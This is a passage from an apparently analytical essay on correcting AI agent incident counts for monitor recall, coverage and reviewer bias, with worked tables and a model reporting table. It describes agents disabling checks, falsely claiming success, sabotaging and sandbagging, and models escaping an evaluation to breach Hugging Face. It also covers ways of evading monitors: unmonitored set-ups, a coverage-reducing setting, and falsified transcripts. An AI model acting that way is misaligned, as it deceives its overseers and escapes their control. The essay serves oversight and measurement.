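| Share of B's work | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| A, confirmed incidents per 100 tasks | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.24 |
| B, confirmed incidents per 100 tasks | 0.64 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| A, after dividing by recall | 1.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| B, after dividing by recall | 0.80 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

B looks worse overall, both before and after the correction for recall, although it has fewer incidents than A on each type of task. To standardise, take a mix of 60% short and 40% long tasks for both:

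A = 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 6.00 = 3.00

B = 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 5.00 = 2.48

With the same mix of tasks, B has 17% fewer incidents than A. B would rank ahead with any fixed mix because it is better on both types of task. If each model were better on one type, the ranking could depend on the mix, so the analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results and use the same one in every period.

Standardisation doesn't correct for differences in recall between models on the same type of task. If recall on B's long tasks is really 0.4, B's true rate on those tasks is 6.25 and its standardised rate is 2.98, almost the same as A's.

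Comparisons of monitor versions also need a fixed mix, in this case of incident categories. Suppose the old version catches 80% of disabled checks and 30% of false claims of success, and the new version catches 85% and 40%. If disabled checks made up 70% of incidents in the old audit and only 30% in the new audit, overall recall would appear to fall from 65% to 54%. With equal weights for the two categories, it rises from 55% to 62.5%.

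### When an old recall no longer applies

Statisticians call a measurement transportable if it also holds for records other than those it was made on. A monitor's recall can stop being transportable even if the monitor has not changed.

Transcript length is the clearest example. If a new model takes on longer jobs and recall falls from 87% to 63%, as it did when Anthropic lengthened its hard test cases, the count of confirmed incidents drops by 28% with no change in behaviour. Standardising by length corrects this only if both periods include transcripts of each length. If the old audit included no very long transcripts, reweighting cannot estimate the monitor's recall on them. Dunn and Beltran make the same point about drugs, where compounds that chemists rejected as unsafe never went through the tests that would have measured their danger.

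Changing the monitored model can raise or lower the monitor's recall. Anthropic reports that the kind of biased reasoning that misled its offline monitor about Mythos 5 has generally declined across its production models, and that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed the least of it in a new test. If the newer models are less persuasive, the monitor will catch a larger share of their misbehaviour, so a model could receive more flags even if it behaves somewhat better.

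Error rates also depend on how difficult the cases are. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision for the neutral prompt was 96% in a balanced sample and 67% in one that deliberately included more difficult responses. The intervals are wide, but an error rate from the difficult sample would clearly be a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Crayton's scorer also sent ambiguous responses to a separate model judge. The overall error rate of such a scorer can change because more cases are ambiguous, even if both parts work as before.

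### Changes of definition

Health agencies that track disease publish dated case definitions, which state what symptoms or test results make a case. A new definition can make old and new counts incomparable, so the agencies note in their tables and charts when it took effect.

Lyme disease in the United States is an example. From 2022, states with many cases could count a person on laboratory evidence alone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 62,551 cases that year, 1.7 times the annual average for 2017 to 2019. The agency attributed the rise mainly to the new method and warned that the change prevented detailed comparison with earlier years. States with few cases still needed clinical information from a doctor, and their counts rose much less, which supports that explanation.

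A note is the minimum, but counting the same cases under both definitions for a year would also measure the size of the jump. The agency has to plan this in advance, because once states stop collecting clinical information, they can't easily recount new cases under the old rule.

AI companies change definitions too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that could help people create novel biological or chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that can "significantly help" such people, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A table that showed only "threshold not met" before and after the change would hide that the threshold had become harder to meet. In the same report, Anthropic did restate an earlier result, changing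 its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" after it discovered the gap in its classifiers.

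## Setting priorities and reporting the corrected figures

Most organisations correct their counts to help them make a decision, usually about which kind of incident to work on first. The obvious method is to multiply each corrected count, and both ends of its interval, by a weight for the harm that a typical incident of that kind does.

The earlier worked audit covered 1,000,000 transcripts and found 3 misses in a sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. Suppose the company considers a disabled check 1.5 times as bad as a false claim of success, and any other incident half as bad.

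| | Corrected count | 95% interval | Weight | Harm | 95% interval for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled checks | 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| False claims of success | 1,065 | 480 to 2,800 | 1 | 1,065 | 480 to 2,800 |
| Other | 433 | 110 to 1,950 | 0.5 | 217 | 55 to 980 |

False claims are slightly more common, but disabled checks probably do more harm, even though the two harm intervals overlap widely. When we repeatedly draw plausible numbers of misses for both categories, based on the audit, false claims do more harm in a little under one draw in five.

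The ranking also depends on the weights, and people may disagree about those more than about the counts. Here, the best estimates put disabled checks first if one disabled check is at least 1.07 times as bad as a false claim. If it is more than 2.8 times as bad, disabled checks come first even when the count of false claims is at the top of its interval and the count of disabled checks is at the bottom of its interval. Two managers who favour weights of 3 and 10 would therefore both rank disabled checks first.

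Weights could be based on a severity scale like the one in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. The scale has four tiers each for overreach and deception, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers don't measure damage, so an agent that deletes a database by accident would be graded low. Incidents in the highest tiers are also the hardest to detect, so recall is probably lowest for the incidents with the most weight. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

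Tiers rank incidents but don't specify how much more an incident in one tier should count than an incident in another. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a hundred incidents in the lowest tier outweigh five in the third tier by 100 to 15. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the five third-tier incidents outweigh the hundred by 500 to 100. A company that uses tiers should try both kinds of scale and report whether the ranking changes.

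### Buying labels where they could change the decision

When intervals overlap, the company can pay for more audit labels. More labels for "other" would not affect the choice, even though it has the widest interval relative to its size. The top of its harm interval, 980, is below the 1,500 that disabled checks have already reached, so no audit result within these intervals would put "other" first.

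False claims could still rank above disabled checks, but only if the monitor missed more than 1,100 of them, and the estimate is 665. If that estimate is right, reviewers would need to read about 22,500 unflagged transcripts in all, instead of 3,000, to rule this out. They can reduce the reading by skipping transcripts in which the agent never claims success. If a simple search shows that only a quarter of the unflagged transcripts contain such a claim, reviewers would need to read only about 5,600 from that quarter.

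Whether even that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. If engineers can fix one problem this month and the other next month, a wrong choice delays the more important fix by only a month, and they should probably start with disabled checks. If the company is choosing a single project for the whole year, a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong one may justify the reading.

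### When reviewers go where they found incidents before

Companies also use the incidents they have already found to decide where to look next, which can make an initial error grow. Suppose two kinds of incident each occur 100 times per period, and equal effort finds 60 of one and 40 of the other. The company then divides its reviewers' time in proportion to those counts, and the number it finds of each kind rises in proportion to the time spent on it.

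| Period | Division of effort | Division of finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 | 60 to 40 |
| 2 | 60 to 40 | 69 to 31 |
| 3 | 69 to 31 | 77 to 23 |
| 4 | 77 to 23 | 84 to 16 |

The ratio of finds grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, because the first kind is 1.5 times as easy to find and gets a growing share of the effort. If both kinds were equally easy to find and the original 60 to 40 split was luck, the split would stay at 60 to 40, with nothing to correct it.

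*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves similar results for police patrols. In its model, one officer covers two districts, and an urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

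If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the likely values depend on how many balls of each color the urn started with. If it started with 60 red and 40 black, the share will probably settle between 50% and 69%. If it started with one of each, every share is equally likely. The department never learns that the districts are alike, because it collects most of its data where it already patrols.

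If two districts' crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. But in an urn model that starts with 100 balls of each colour, and where balls are never removed, it would take roughly three trillion discovered crimes to reduce the safer district's share to 10%. Patrols concentrate much faster when the gap is wider or the system relies on recent data. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, nearly all patrols went to one district within 1,000 days. The true rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, would have justified sending that district 57% of the patrols.

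Crime reports from residents reduce the problem, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 57%. Reports from users and staff could steady a company's allocation of reviewers in the same way, provided that people don't report more where reviewers are already looking.

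The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes before they enter the data. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the department drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol rate, just as an audit weights each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. It also works with software that the department can't alter, because it changes only the input. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, the forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the correct share instead of drifting away.

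In the example with reviewers, the second period's finds are 72 and 32. Dividing them by the relative effort, 1.2 and 0.8, gives 60 and 40 again. This stops the drift, but the result is still wrong because the two kinds are equally common. The correction assumes that an hour of searching uncovers the same share of incidents everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail when this isn't true. The company must also divide by recall at equal effort, 0.6 and 0.4, to get 100 of each.

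The loop can also start with how developers assign monitors, as well as with how reviewers spend their time. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, AI developers often run cheap monitors on most activity and save stronger ones for activity they consider risky. If developers judge risk by past finds, the stronger monitors will catch more problems in the activity they cover, and that activity will keep seeming risky.

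The best protection is a fixed minimum of random review for every category. In the example, reserving a fifth of the effort and dividing it equally would limit the split of finds to about 83 to 17. That is still badly wrong, so spreading reviewers more evenly isn't enough. The minimum is useful mainly because it supplies a random sample that earlier finds haven't influenced. The company should base its statistics on that sample, with the usual weights, and use the targeted searches to find problems to fix.

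Nobody knows a transcript's category until someone reads it, so the company has to set the minimum for groups it can identify in advance, such as teams or types of work, and ask reviewers to check each transcript for every category. If 1% of the transcripts from one type of work contain an incident, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time.

### How many incidents a count of zero allows

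A category with no confirmed incidents comes last in any harm-weighted ranking, because zero times any weight is zero. The true number can still be large. Suppose incidents happen at random, with an average of μ in a period, and the monitor flags each one with probability r. The average number of flags is then r × μ, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rμ). This falls to 5% when rμ is about 3, so after a period with no flags,

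95% upper bound on the average number of incidents = 3 / r

The upper bound on the average number of incidents over similar periods is 3 if recall is 1, 30 if it is 0.1 and 300 if it is 0.01. With perfect recall, no detections means that no incidents happened in this period, although the average could still be as high as 3. When recall is low, the bound on the number that actually happened is nearly the same as the bound on the average, at 28 for a recall of 0.1 and 298 for a recall of 0.01.

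Biologists face this problem when they search for birds and bats killed by wind turbines, since searchers overlook some carcasses and scavengers remove others. Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of Absence software*, point out that finding no carcasses is convincing if searchers detect nearly all of them, but otherwise many animals may still have died. *Estimating wind turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that deaths are below a chosen limit. If every death total is assumed equally likely before the search and searchers find nothing, the probability that no more than five animals died is 98% when the detection rate is 50%, but only 47% when it is 10%.

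Chance discoveries outside the planned searches can help too, but only if researchers know how likely people are to make them. *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation* warns that misjudging this probability can strongly bias the upper bound of the estimate. Staff reports about AI agents also add information, but a company rarely knows what share of incidents its staff would notice.

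The upper bound is useful for deciding what to measure, but ranking categories by it would be a mistake because an untested category would always come first. If a sabotaged experiment is 1,000 times as bad as a false claim of success and recall for sabotage is 0.1, a count of zero is consistent with up to 30,000 units of harm, far more than any category in the first table. The company needs a better estimate of that recall before it can say that sabotage is a low priority.

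### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) from its internal coding agents. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

If recall for the most severe incidents was 1%, the upper bound is 300, or one in 100,000 of the 30 million trajectories. Detecting none is therefore good evidence that such incidents were rare in the monitored work, unless recall was extremely low. It is much weaker evidence that none occurred, which matters more if one act of sabotage could do great harm. If the monitor can't recognise some kind of severe incident at all, detecting none gives no upper bound for that kind.

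OpenAI's evidence for high recall was that the monitor caught everything staff reported. GovAI considers this evidence weak because staff may notice only obvious cases. Suppose a fifth of severe incidents are obvious, staff report only those, and the monitor catches all of them but only a tenth of the rest. Its recall on staff reports is 100%, but its true recall is 28%, and correcting for this raises the bound from 3 incidents to 11.

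The 1,000 moderate alerts are hard to compare with other figures. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate that OpenAI's monitoring escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding trajectories for review. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of each of two kinds of misbehaviour in about 2% of sessions, at least 200 times OpenAI's escalation rate. Its severe cases included agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval, which OpenAI may grade less harshly. The models, the users and the users' rules also differed. These differences probably explain more of the gap than recall does, but nobody can tell how much without running both monitors on the same sessions.

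The zero also covers only the work that the monitor read. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. But this figure was for coding agents, and the company's most serious known incident did not involve that traffic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity evaluation that July escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on those evaluations, so a count of their alerts would have left out the incident, however good their recall was.

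OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That suggests the main problem was coverage. But the company had used the incident to improve the monitor's recall for such behaviour, so the test may overstate what the monitor would have caught at the time.

Even a monitor that reads every transcript may miss some of what agents did, because transcripts can be incomplete or inaccurate. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside investigators estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the incident. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and results differ from what happened.

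OpenAI has since required this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Later alert counts will therefore cover more activity than the March figures, so a rise could be due to the wider coverage.

### What companies should report

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

1. The share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
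2. The share of artificial attack transcripts that the monitoring pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. The share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is to make the artificial attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of incidents that make it through every stage of the pipeline. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a person. The recommendations don't include reporting separate figures for each kind of attack, but they should, because a single figure depends on the mix of attacks that the company happened to write.

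Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole pipeline at once. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout its agents' activity and report the share that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Measuring the whole pipeline avoids the errors of testing each stage separately, but it doesn't show which stage failed. It probably also overstates detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

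Human reviewers particularly need such a test because they see so few transcripts. From Anthropic's figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that its monitors flag about 100,000 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts they read each week on the company's most-used internal platform. People review about 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues know of no company that has published a test of its human reviewers comparable to the tests of its monitors.

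Time to detection affects the counts as well as the damage. If reviewers confirm half of a month's incidents by the end of that month and the rest a month later, the latest month will always show only half of its incidents. A surge in flags makes the delay longer. At 50 reviews a week, reviewers would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags. Recent counts should therefore be marked as provisional, with an estimate of how much they usually rise.

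### A model table

The company with the 1,000,000 monitored transcripts could report its results as follows. Its agents produced 1,100,000 transcripts in ordinary work and another 50,000 in evaluations, which the monitor did not cover. To test how well the pipeline detects sabotage, the company planted 20 artificial incidents at the start of it, and reviewers confirmed 12.

| Category | Coverage | Confirmed count | Recall and its source | Corrected count | 95% interval |
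|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled checks | 91% | 1,000 | 100% (audit, no misses) | 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| False claims of success | 91% | 400 | 38% (audit, 2 misses) | 1,065 | 480 to 2,800 |
| Other | 91% | 100 | 23% (audit, 1 miss) | 433 | 110 to 1,950 |
| Sabotage | 91% | 0 | 60% (12 of 20 planted incidents) | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| Sandbagging | 91% | 0 | unknown | not estimated | none |
| All incidents in evaluations | 0% | none possible | not applicable | not estimated | none |

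The corrected counts cover only the transcripts that the monitor read. A reader who thinks the unread transcripts are similar can divide by 0.91 to estimate the counts for all transcripts, but the company shouldn't make this adjustment without saying so. The confirmed counts for sabotage and sandbagging are both zero, but only sabotage has any evidence about what the monitor would have caught.

The limit of 8 for sabotage uses 36%, the lower end of the interval for recall, because 20 planted incidents give only a rough estimate of recall. It also assumes that real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage. The audit doesn't need this assumption, as long as reviewers can recognise sabotage when they read it, but its limit is much higher, because finding no sabotage in 3,000 unflagged transcripts is compatible with nearly 1,000 cases in the rest. The company should give both limits in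 a note, since readers who distrust the planted incidents can rely only on the larger one.

The notes should also state the period covered, the monitor version, each category's definition and how many flags reviewers dismissed as false alarms. Harm weights belong in a separate table, so that readers who disagree with them can apply their own to the same counts.

### Should companies publish recall by category?

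A table like this shows where a monitor is weak. An AI agent trying to avoid detection, or a person directing it, could learn from the table that false claims are less likely to be caught than disabled checks. Companies train language models on public text, so the figures could reach the models they describe. Coverage figures may be even more dangerous, because moving to unmonitored software can take less skill than disguising an action. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting made an agent's activity much less likely to reach the monitor.

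That flaw was a usable method, unlike a recall figure. An agent that knows the monitor catches 38% of false claims still doesn't know how to make its own claim one of the 62% it misses. Some weaknesses are already public, such as the difficulty Anthropic's monitors have with sandbagging. Many of the incidents in these statistics are also accidents or careless work, and an agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake isn't choosing a category with low recall.

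A stronger reason for companies to keep quiet may be that low recall raises their corrected counts. A competitor that publishes only its confirmed incidents will look safer. In METR's catalogue, 21 of the 24 incidents from public documents came from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI post. This probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their agents behave. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that voluntary outside assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse to take part. A reporting requirement that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage.

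If the company left out only the recall column, readers could still calculate recall by dividing the 400 confirmed false claims by the corrected 1,065, which gives 38%. To keep recall secret, the company would have to withhold the confirmed counts too, and readers would then have to trust the correction without seeing how large it was.

Someone independent would therefore need to check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have and having them publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest confidential reports to the government as another option. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, because redactions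 removed most of the decisive evidence from the most extensive independent assessment so far.

The case for secrecy is strongest for deliberate sabotage and weak for accidents and careless work. A company could publish exact recall for accidents and careless work, and give evaluators the full results for sabotage, including test transcripts. The public would need only a range for sabotage recall to interpret a count of zero. If evaluators confirm that this recall is above 50%, readers know that the upper bound is 6 incidents, and a would-be saboteur learns very little.
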